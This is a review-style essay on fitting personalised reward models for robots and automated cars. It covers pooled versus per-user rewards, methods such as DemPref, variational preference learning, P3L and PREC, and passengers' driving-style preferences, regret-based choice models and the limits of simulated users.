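*Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* (Clites, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) used a similar test with seven people who had lost a leg below the knee. Each person walked on an artificial foot and adjusted its ankle stiffness with an unmarked dial. They did this three times at each of three speeds: their usual treadmill speed, 30% slower and 30% faster. After each trial, the researchers changed the stiffness at random by up to 25% so that people could not leave the dial alone.

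Six of the seven people preferred a softer ankle at their usual speed than at either of the other two speeds. A program that collected one person's answers at different speeds and ignored the speed could wrongly classify those answers as inconsistent. Hertel and colleagues found the same difficulty between household tasks, but here it arises within a single task.

All these repeats took place within a short time. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025), Bıyık writes that people's preferences change as they interact with the world and with the AI system, and describes a method for learning rewards that change in this way. This is an assumption behind the method, not a measurement of how much preferences change over weeks or months of living with a robot.

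Two studies found little evidence that a robot could work out a new user's preferences without asking. Clites and colleagues found no significant correlation between preferred stiffness and body mass, but with seven people a simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. *The impact of gait pattern personalization on the perception of rigid robotic guidance* compared three gaits in an exoskeleton that guided the wearer's legs: one that a model had predicted for that person, a standard one and a random one. The pilot study found no significant differences in enjoyment, comfort or naturalness, and the personalised gait felt slightly more strenuous than the standard one.

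One explanation, proposed in the study's 2025 preprint, is that walking in an exoskeleton is so unlike ordinary walking that people don't notice finer differences between gaits. But the personalised gait was also only a model's prediction, so the wearers might still have preferred a gait they had tuned themselves. Together with the weak demographic effects in Hostettler's study, these results suggest that a robot will usually have to learn a new user's preferences from that user's own answers.

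## How can a reward be fitted to a new user?

The simplest way to learn from many people is to fit a single reward model, called a pooled reward, to all their answers. Suppose 60% of people choose a fast motion and 40% choose a slow one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone prefers the fast motion depends on g, its return minus the slow motion's return. The fit sets this chance to 60%, so exp(g) = 0.6/0.4 and g = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The robot picks the motion with the higher return, however small the difference, so it always moves fast and 40% of its users never get the motion they want.

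The pooled reward also understates how much people care about speed. If moving fast carries a separate penalty of 0.5, the robot always moves slowly, even if the 60% would accept that penalty. The fit would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the fast motion 60% of the time. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two cases. People with firm preferences who make no mistakes would always repeat their answer, while nearly indifferent people would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A pooled fit can't detect this difference because it doesn't use the record of who gave which answers.

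A pooled reward can even fail every user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) simulated users who each wanted a robot to reach one of two goals in a maze. The policy trained on the pooled reward went to a place that suited neither group. This can happen, for example, in a straight corridor with a goal at each end. If half the users want each goal, then for any two points in the corridor, half the users prefer the one on the left and half prefer the one on the right. The pooled reward is therefore flat and doesn't steer the robot toward either end. In another simulated task, most users wanted a bowl on the desk, and the pooled reward matched the majority's preference.

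### A separate reward for each user

The most direct way is to fit a reward to one person's answers alone. One person gives few answers, so the reward has to be simple. In DemPref, which Palan and colleagues tested on a robot arm, the reward is a weighted sum of three known features: the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from a box.

The program starts by treating all weights w as equally likely, within a fixed overall size. A demonstration ξ with features Φ(ξ) changes their probabilities to

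P(w | ξ) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(ξ)),

where β expresses how skilfully the program expects people to demonstrate. The program then asks for comparisons, choosing informative pairs much as Sadigh and colleagues' method does.

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, one for a hurried user and one for a cautious user. The demonstration passes close to the box and scores 2 under the hurried weights and 1 under the cautious ones. With β = 1, the probability that the user is hurried rises from 50% to 73%. But the user may have passed close to the box because the arm was hard to steer. The program then shows a fast path near the box and a slow path around it, and the user picks the slow one. If a hurried user would choose the slow path 10% of the time and a cautious user 80%, the probability that the user is hurried falls to 25%, so this one comparison outweighs the demonstration.

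In simulations where a program answered in place of a user, one demonstration and ten comparisons determined the weights as accurately as 20 to 35 comparisons alone. More demonstrations didn't always help. For the simulated arm, three demonstrations gave less accurate weights than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

In the study with 15 people, training the arm took each participant about 30 minutes. The program needed about 45 seconds to compute each of the 15 questions, or 11 minutes in total, and several participants complained about the wait. More participants preferred this method than preferred giving five demonstrations (p = 0.02), though they didn't find it significantly easier.

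Each reward came from one real person's answers, but the researchers told all these participants to aim for the same behaviour. The study therefore shows that individuals can train a usable reward with little effort, but it provides little evidence about whether the method captures differences in taste.

### Placing a user among earlier users

A new user may resemble people who have already answered many questions. Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, uses this by training two networks together. The first, an encoder, takes a few comparisons from one user and turns them into a code z, a list of 8 to 32 numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. The second is a reward model that takes the code as an extra input, so the same state can have different rewards for different users. Training maximises the average over users of

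log P(answers | z) − D(q(z | answers), p(z)).

The first term is higher when the code helps predict the user's answers. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution over codes for this user, p is the distribution for users in general, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. This term keeps the codes of different users in a common region, so the researchers can train one policy in advance on codes drawn from p. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder produces a code, and the policy adapts to it without further training.

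The training data must show which answers came from the same person. The learned rewards can also be much larger for some codes than for others, which disrupts the training of a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward of a state with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other recorded states, which always lies between 0 and 1.

All the users in the tests were simulated. In the maze, the policy reached each user's goal almost as reliably as a policy that was given the goal. The method also worked with ten possible goals, and with 100 users who each ranked five places for a bowl. In the bowl task, the robot could already move and place things, so the policy only had to choose a location.

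New users answered between 2 and 16 questions. When the program chose the questions that would reveal most about the code, it needed a quarter to half as many as when it chose questions at random. Random questions are often uninformative. In a kitchen-tidying task, for example, some simulated users sorted objects by function and others by material, so asking about an object that both groups put in the same place didn't show which group a user belonged to.

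Real people would probably need more questions than this. Lyu and colleagues' repeated comparisons suggested an error rate of about 12%. At that rate, a person who answers two questions gets at least one wrong 23% of the time, and so few answers do little to correct the mistake. Earlier users also have to provide a lot of data, since training used 5,000 sets of answers for the maze and 10,000 for a task in which an arm moved a box.

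A later test was much less favourable. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on simulated users who wanted something that no user in the training data had wanted. After 30 answers from each new user, it predicted about 42% of their other comparisons in a driving task and in a reaching task, worse than guessing. The results varied widely between runs. The difficulty of placing a new user among earlier ones with different preferences can't be the whole explanation, because the method predicted only 52% for familiar users in the reaching task. Kalra and colleagues found that the codes sometimes collapsed, meaning that they no longer depended on the user's answers. They also adapted the method from comparisons of single states to comparisons of long trajectories, so this isn't quite a test of the original.

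Their alternative, P3L, represents each trajectory as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's. It finds the main directions in which these differences vary across the crowd. One direction might run from slow to fast, and the method also keeps its reverse, from fast to slow. A new user's reward is a weighted mixture of these directions, with each direction weighted in proportion to the average probability (geometric mean) it assigns to the user's answers. If that average is 0.8 for "faster is better" and 0.2 for "slower is better", the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mixture favours speed.

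One version of P3L works without records of who gave which answer in the crowd's data. On the simulated users with new wishes, it correctly predicted 78% of comparisons in the driving task and 94% in the reaching task. A version that used the annotators' identities correctly predicted 81% and 100% respectively.

The results were less encouraging for policies trained on these rewards. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted one of four jobs done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The version with identities predicted 78% of comparisons correctly, and its policies did the right job 66% of the time. The version without identities predicted 72% correctly, but its policies did the right job only 5% of the time. As with Tien and colleagues' misidentified rewards, this failure was hard to foresee from accuracy on comparisons.

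### A few rewards for groups of users

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between one reward for everybody and one for each person. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a small number of groups and fits a reward to each group. Users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing clips.

PREC first trains an encoder that turns a state and action into a list of numbers from which another network can predict how the state will change. This step uses everyone's recordings but none of their labels, so labelling errors can't affect it. With the encoder fixed, PREC then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward best predicts their labels and retraining each group's reward on its members' labels. Labels from users outside the group also count, with a weight of 0.05, which keeps a small group's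 reward from fitting its members' mistakes too closely.

Choosing a group for a user takes far less information than learning a reward from scratch. Suppose two groups are equally likely at the start, and one group's reward gives each of the user's 50 labels a probability of 0.7 while the other's gives each a probability of 0.6. Neither reward predicts the labels well, but the labels make the odds in favour of the first group (0.7/0.6)⁵⁰, or more than 2,000 to 1.

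The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stable posture, a steady direction and keeping to a target speed. A program used these weights to score each clip between 0 and 1, and labelled it good if the score was above 0.5. It labelled 50 clips per user for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. In further tests, the researchers introduced errors into 16% or 28% of the labels.

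PREC sorted the users only slightly better than simpler methods when there were two groups, but much better when there were five. With five groups, its average silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups separate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.54. The next best method scored 0.27, even though it had access to the three qualities that determined the labels and PREC did not.

The researchers then trained a policy for each group and scored its behaviour by each member's standards. Without label errors, PREC with three or five groups had the highest average score on all four robots, ahead of a pooled reward, individual rewards and variational preference learning. It also had the highest average among the worst-off 30% of users. These advantages largely persisted with label errors. Individual rewards did poorly because 50 or 100 labels are too few to train a neural network. Fifteen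 comparisons were enough for DemPref because it had only three weights to learn.

PREC scored better than the alternatives but still poorly on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its average score over two, three and five groups was 0.47, just below the 0.5 that these users required to call a clip good, and the worst-off 30% averaged only 0.17. The scores were also for the same 30 users whose labels trained the rewards, so they don't show how well PREC would serve someone who joined later. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

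Their main argument for groups is that they make safety checks more practical. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer might manage this for three walking policies, but could hardly do it for a new policy for every patient. With PREC, the manufacturer chooses the number of groups and can test every policy before anyone uses it. With variational preference learning, there is no finite list of policies to test, because each new code can produce untested behaviour.

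When users are grouped and each group gets one policy, some users fall between groups. Suppose people's preferred speeds are spread evenly from 1 to 10. A single policy set to 5.5 is wrong by up to 4.5. Three policies, each set to the middle of an equal share of the range, are wrong by at most 1.5, and five by at most 0.9. The first few policies therefore bring most of the benefit when one or two quantities can describe how users differ, but if users vary independently in many ways, a few policies cover them much less well.

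### Separate axes of quality

Two people may disagree about which of two clips is better overall but agree about which is faster. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* therefore asks people to compare clips on several axes described in ordinary language, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. A single reward model takes a video and the name of an axis and returns a score. It is trained on the comparisons for each axis using the Bradley-Terry model.

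The method trains a policy to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with each recording's scores written into the instruction, instead of adding the scores into one reward. The policy learns what both fast and slow attempts look like. To get a fast and careful attempt, the user asks for high scores on both axes. The scores are standardised, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average recording.

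On the real arm, with human annotators, the method averaged a 75% success rate, 38 percentage points higher than the next best method, which imitated the demonstrations and successful practice attempts. The researchers had fixed the axes in advance for three of the four tasks. Annotators named their own axes only for plating toast, where the method succeeded 70% of the time and the next best method 30%.

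Judging a pair of videos on several axes takes longer than making a single overall judgement, but each answer takes less time. For the toast, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair, under 41 different labels. Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall judgement, because the annotator watched the two videos only once for all the axes. A pair therefore took roughly 2.7 times as long.

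Because the axes already exist, a new user only has to say how much of each quality they want, which in principle requires no new comparisons. The bowl task tested whether the robot responds to such requests. When asked for a particular one of three bowls, the robot put the cube in the right one 81% of the time, compared with 43% for the best method that used a single overall preference. The policy could also combine qualities that never appeared together in the recordings. In a simulated task, the recordings showed a nut being placed quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right. The policy placed the nut on the right peg in about 253 steps on average, compared with more than 390 for policies trained on one overall preference.

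The study didn't test whether people who hadn't helped train the robot could get the behaviour they wanted. A new user might also mean something different by an axis. If half the annotators take "careful" to mean slow and half take it to mean well away from people, the reward for "careful" itself pools both meanings. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' participants disagreed similarly about distance from a stove. The policy also has a fixed list of axes, so it must be retrained to meet a wish that the list doesn't cover.

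de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, apply the idea of adjustable objectives to a wheeled robot. Their policy takes three weights as inputs: one for saving time, one for keeping at least two metres from a person, and one for resembling a demonstrated path. Changing the weights changes the route without retraining, and the policy also worked on two real robots. The designers fixed the weight for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, so a user who asks for speed can't reduce it. However, the demonstrated path was a pattern that they invented for the test, and no users expressed preferences.

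### What each user has to provide

The methods ask for very different amounts of data from earlier users and from the new one.

| Method | Data from earlier users | Data from the new user | New users tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemPref | None | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons | 15 real people, all given the same goal |
| Variational preference learning | 5,000 to 10,000 sets of answers | 2 to 16 comparisons | Simulated |
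| P3L | Comparisons from a crowd | 30 comparisons in the test with new wishes | Simulated |
| PREC | 50 to 100 labels from each of 30 users | Not tested | None |
| Freeform preferences | 239 to 325 pairs per task, each judged on several axes | A target score for each axis | None |

The simulated users make the problem easier than real people would. Most of them have one fixed wish or a fixed set of weights, and they judge only qualities that the researchers thought of. Real users may change their minds as they watch the robot, as one of Lyu and colleagues' participants did about collisions. A robot that asks only a few questions at the start would miss such a change unless it asked again later.

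### Telling the robot in words

A user who can say what they want may not need to have it inferred from comparisons, provided the robot follows the request. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six robot policies do so by giving them a task and a preference that didn't change the task's goal. Some preferences concerned the motion, such as avoiding a certain object, and others concerned a skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle. A third kind described the user. For example, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

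All the tests were in simulation. Programs generated the demonstrations and scored each attempt 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it satisfied the preference. For some preferences, the scoring used a vision-language model to check images. Attempts that failed the task always scored 0.

Without special training, the policies mostly ignored the preferences. The best of them, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference. With a preference about skill, it completed every task but scored only 25% on satisfying the preference. With a preference about motion, it completed 97.5% and scored 24.4%. It would get these same scores if each completed task earned a quarter of a point. When given a description of the user, π0.5 completed only 19% of tasks, because these descriptions often changed which object the robot should handle or where it should go.

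Further training on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour helped greatly in familiar scenes, raising success to 85% and satisfaction to 82%. When the layout was new but the tasks and preferences were the same, these figures fell to 37% and 28%. Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more layouts worked better than repeating them in a few, much as Palan and colleagues expected for their robot arm. Adding demonstrations that expressed no preference also helped, probably by showing which parts of the behaviour belong to the task and which to the preference.

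Users often hint at a preference instead of stating it, for example by saying that a mug has just come out of the microwave. The policy trained only on stated preferences completed 44% of tasks with such indirect wording. Mixing ordinary task demonstrations into its training raised this to 73%, but lowered success with stated preferences about motion from 90% to 67%.

The policy had even more trouble combining preferences. After learning two preferences separately, it satisfied both together in 25% of trials. When it was trained on one preference alone and on the two together, it never satisfied the other one on its own. Users of a household robot would rarely have only one preference at a time. Fifteen people gave the benchmark's preferences an average realism rating of 8.35 out of 10, but none of them asked a robot for something they wanted themselves.

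## Does a learned reward capture what users want?

Demonstrating a task and choosing between two clips reveal different things about what people want, but neither shows whether they would be content to live with the resulting behaviour. Someone may drive fast and ask for a fast car, yet dislike riding in one that drives as they do. A reward fitted to their driving would then describe it accurately but still produce a ride they dislike. Much of the evidence comes from cars, because most adults can show how they drive and then ride as passengers.

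### Driving and being driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), 15 students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, the students were passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the route in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own. People in a pilot study had recognised themselves by their trouble with the brakes, so the researchers changed the scenery and the task order, and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble.

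After each task, the passengers rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

People preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), but they usually thought the style they preferred was their own. On each task, 80% to 93% gave their highest rating to the style they believed was closest to their own, yet 46% to 67% failed to identify their actual style. The defensiveness of the style people preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but that belief correlated at only 0.40 with how they actually drove.

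These people might well have asked for a car that drives as they do, but many would have been happier with a more careful one. The correlation of 0.86 between their ratings of preference and similarity may overstate how much resemblance matters, because they gave both ratings in the same interview. Someone who enjoys a ride may conclude that they drive that way themselves.

The gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred varied by task, and was significant in only two of the four: changing lanes while a fast car approached in the next lane, and stopping at a light before turning left. When a slowing car forced a lane change, people on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. Several had left more room than even the defensive car did. One person, shown their own driving in disguise, said it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Making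 every car more cautious than its owner by a fixed amount would therefore not close the gap.

The study had only 15 participants, and six of them never preferred another style to their own. The significance test treated about 60 choices as independent although they came from the same 15 people, which probably makes the p-value too low. The simulator did not move, and each ride lasted at most about four minutes.

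### Later driving studies

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) analysed 32 people's ratings of driving styles on a winding rural road, using a simulator that moves. The car controlled its own speed even when people drove, so a replay of someone's drive reproduced only their steering. The alternatives to the replay were a passive style, a sporty style and one that kept to the centre of the lane. The passive car accelerated gently, cut corners only slightly and moved aside for oncoming trucks.

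| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.06 | 6.96 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 |

Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, which supports Basu and colleagues' finding that people don't know their own style well. However, passengers' ratings of how relaxed they felt during the ride put the four styles in the same order in rain and dry weather, on bends and straights, and with or without oncoming trucks. The situation changed only how large the differences were. Half of the participants had never driven in a simulator before, so they may have disliked their own clumsy steering there rather than their style.

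People differ in whether they want a car to drive more cautiously or more aggressively than they do. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to describe a person's driving style with three numbers. Shifting these numbers one way made a copy of the person's driving more aggressive, and shifting them the other way made it more cautious. Of the 24 people who tried these versions on a simulated highway, more than 25% preferred the cautious version to the unchanged copy, while more than 20% preferred the aggressive one.

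People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the copy. More conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version. Perceived similarity correlated with trust at 0.16 and with competence at 0.27. Both are much lower than the 0.86 in Basu and colleagues' study, although the questions were different. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with so many correlations from 24 people, some may be due to chance.

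People in these studies could choose only among styles that the researchers had prepared. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke instead let 14 people adjust a simulated car's driving style through an on-screen interface. The participants chose lower speeds, smoother acceleration, larger gaps and a more central lane position than when they drove themselves. Hertel and colleagues' users similarly wanted a robot arm to move more smoothly than they had moved it themselves.

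A car could also copy only some parts of a person's driving. Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, studied how an automated car's similarity to people's own driving affects their comfort. Chen Peng suggests in a doctoral thesis that matching a user's speed could improve comfort, while matching their lateral jerk, or how quickly sideways acceleration changes, might reduce it.

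*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) tested 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a motorway near Stuttgart. Participants drove half of the route normally and the other half as they would want an automated car to drive. They then rode in an automated car that drove defensively and never exceeded 130 km/h. Defensive to moderate drivers, whose style was similar to the car's, found it more comfortable than more aggressive drivers did, though the two groups thought it equally safe.

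In Haselberger and colleagues' study, drivers whose own style was more aggressive were less comfortable in a defensive car, which fits the finding in *MAVERIC* that some people want the car to drive faster. But the car drove only defensively, so the study can't show whether those drivers would have preferred an aggressive style. Participants trusted automated driving more after the ride, and the difference between their style and the car's had no detectable effect on this increase. The researchers suggest that people may come to accept more aggressive driving as their trust grows. If so, preferences from a first ride would be a poor guide to what people want after a year with the car.

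### What people compare when they choose

Asking people to compare trajectories avoids copying their driving, but the program still needs a model of how they choose. The Bradley-Terry model, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall regret. When every action has a certain outcome, a clip's regret is

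V(start) − (sum of the rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the best return still achievable from a state. The chance of preferring clip A to clip B follows the same curve as before, but depends on B's regret minus A's instead of the difference in return.

Suppose a robot arm loses one point for every step until its cup is on the table, and the table is six steps away. In clip A the arm moves two steps towards the table, and in clip B it moves two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each half the time. The best achievable return is −6 from the start, −4 from the end of clip A and −8 from the end of clip B, so A's regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 and B's is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model predicts that people choose A 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what a person would do.

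The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, so the summed reward is higher for the car that is about to crash.

To see which model fits people better, the researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 online workers. The clips showed a delivery van on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. On the usual measure of prediction error, where lower is better, guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The summed-reward model gave the answers people chose a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers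 well.

The researchers then used the answers to train policies. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always produced nearly optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the summed-reward model. Some comparisons had been collected only to help the summed-reward model, and without them it did worse than random behaviour.

The experiment shows how people judge progress towards a goal they have been given. It gives limited evidence about personal taste, because the researchers taught the workers what every outcome was worth and excluded those who scored poorly on a comprehension test. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they don't know the task well.

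The difference matters for transfer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward. The program then learns each action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret, and treats it as the reward.

This mistake can be harmless until the dynamics change. In the earlier example, "left" pushes the cup onto a coaster worth 10 and "right" pushes it onto wood worth 6. The advantage is 0 for "left" and −4 for "right", so a robot trained on these numbers correctly chooses "left". If crossed wires make "left" push the cup onto the wood, the numbers stay the same because the model scores only states and actions, so the robot still chooses "left". Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons, interpreted correctly, identify the best policies,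 but their proof covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Learning a reward from demonstrations also requires a model of how the person chooses. Suppose a robot can stop at a nearby place worth 1, which is one step away, or go on to a goal worth 3, which is eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal is the better choice, because its discounted value is 3 × 0.9⁸, or about 1.29, and the nearby place's is 0.9. A short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.7 stops at the nearby place, because those values become about 0.17 for the goal and 0.7 for the nearby place. A program that assumes the person has a factor of 0.9 and makes no mistakes would infer that the goal is worth less than about 2.1. A robot trained on that value would stop at the nearby place too, even though the person values the goal at 3.

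*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of error with simulated people. The learned reward was much less accurate, including in a driving task, when short-sighted people were modelled as far-sighted people who made random mistakes. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked much better than ignoring the bias. This is encouraging because researchers are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than to know how short-sighted they are.

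Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the model of the person has to be. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. To prove this, they construct a person who differs from the model only in the probability of taking the exact actions in the recordings. They consider such a person unlikely in practice.

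They also prove a more reassuring result. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward, and θ̂ the program's estimate of them. Under a condition on how people respond to changes in reward,

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, averaged over the states the person visits, and c is a constant that depends on the condition. The condition roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward value rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as the value rises further. Because the left side is squared, halving the guaranteed error requires reducing D to a quarter.

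The researchers tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play therefore gave wrong estimates of where they wanted to land. Its error in locating the pad fell steadily as the researchers made its assumptions about how people play more realistic.

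The test was easier than the problem a designer would face. The reward had only one unknown number, and the researchers could move the model straight towards the real players because they had trained a network to imitate them. A designer usually doesn't know which way the model is wrong. Even a perfect model of Basu and colleagues' drivers would have shown only what they wanted while driving, and many of them wanted something different as passengers.

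### When users rate the result

The most direct test is to fit a reward to a user's answers, let the robot act on it, and ask the user about the result. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) did this with ten people and a Fetch robot that played a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know the scores or where the targets were, and had to learn a reward for the speed and angle of its shot.

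The researchers compared three methods, each with 15 comparisons per person. Their own method used a Gaussian process, a flexible function that gives similar shots similar rewards and estimates the uncertainty in those rewards, and it chose informative comparisons. The second method also used a Gaussian process but chose comparisons at random. The third chose informative comparisons but assumed the reward was a weighted sum of speed and angle. The robot then took one shot with each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

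| Method | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The full method was significantly better than the others on both measures. The two baselines predicted comparisons equally well, but their shots had quite different ratings. With ten people and only five test comparisons each, this mismatch could be due to chance, though it would also follow from how the methods work. A weighted sum can rank many pairs correctly, but it always favours extreme speeds and angles, so its best shot can never be at a target in the middle.

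These ratings show that the robot could learn an unfamiliar goal from a few answers. They are weak evidence of what living with a robot would be like, because each person saw only one shot per method and judged it against scores they had just made up. Palan and colleagues' participants also judged the trained behaviour, but the researchers had given them all the same goal.

Other studies of personalised driving did not run this test. Katz and colleagues measured how well learned rewards predicted drivers' answers and inspected the resulting trajectories themselves, but did not ask the drivers to rate them. In *Drive My Way* (2026), people watched short clips of a car that had been told to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively, and judged whether its driving matched the instruction. Their judgements do not show whether they would want to ride in the car.

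### What simulated users leave out

Much of the evidence on reward learning comes from programs that answer in place of people. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, generated a random reward function and simulated a person who chose the trajectory with the higher reward after random noise was added.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses three invented passengers. Alice's score at any moment is the car's speed. Bob's is the speed minus 2 times the forward acceleration, minus 3 times the sideways acceleration, and minus 4 times a motion-sickness score. Zoey reacts to motion sickness only beyond a threshold. The paper describes the three as test cases, not as models of real passengers.

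Tests like these use the same formula to represent the user's wishes and to judge the result, so a robot that recovers Bob's formula and drives accordingly satisfies Bob by definition. Describing Basu and colleagues' participants would take at least three formulas: one for how they drive, one for how they think they drive, and one for how they like to be driven. A simulation with a single formula can't test what happens when these differ.

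Simulated mistakes are also easier to correct than many human ones. More answers will average out the errors of a judge who errs at random 12% of the time, but a player who misjudges gravity will repeat the same mistake over a hundred more landings. Most simulated judges also add up rewards within a clip, so the Bradley-Terry model fits them by design, whereas the judgements of Knox and colleagues' workers were closer to the regret model. Even the person who wrote a formula may often disagree with it, as in Merk and colleagues' drone study.

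Simulated users are still useful for checking whether a program can recover a known reward, because a method that fails this test is unlikely to work with a real passenger.

### What people can choose but not demonstrate

These problems do not make demonstrations a better source than comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues point out that people often find it hard to steer an arm with many joints. They also cite Basu and colleagues' finding that people may not want a car to drive as they do, even when they can easily demonstrate their own driving. In the mini-golf study, a user could teach the robot to hit a favourite target without knowing how to make the shot.

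Choices can even reveal preferences that people are barely aware of. In Haselberger and colleagues' study, the passive driving style moved the car about 22 cm away from the centre of the lane when a truck came towards it. Only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic, yet the passive style was the only one whose relaxation ratings did not fall significantly when trucks approached. Few of these passengers could have asked for the adjustment, and their demonstrations wouldn't reveal it either if they don't make it when they drive.

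Comparisons can reveal a preference only if the options differ in the right way. If Basu and colleagues had offered only each person's own style and the aggressive one, they might have concluded that people want a car that drives as they do. A choice between two whole rides also doesn't show whether someone objected to the speed or to the gap to the car ahead, though asking about each aspect of the ride separately could help.

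People also have to experience what they are judging. A short clip doesn't convey how a bend feels or whether a style becomes tiresome. Comparing real rides would capture more of this but take far longer. Christiano and colleagues' judges needed about four seconds for each pair of short clips, so 15 pairs would take them a minute, while 15 pairs of four-minute rides would take two hours.
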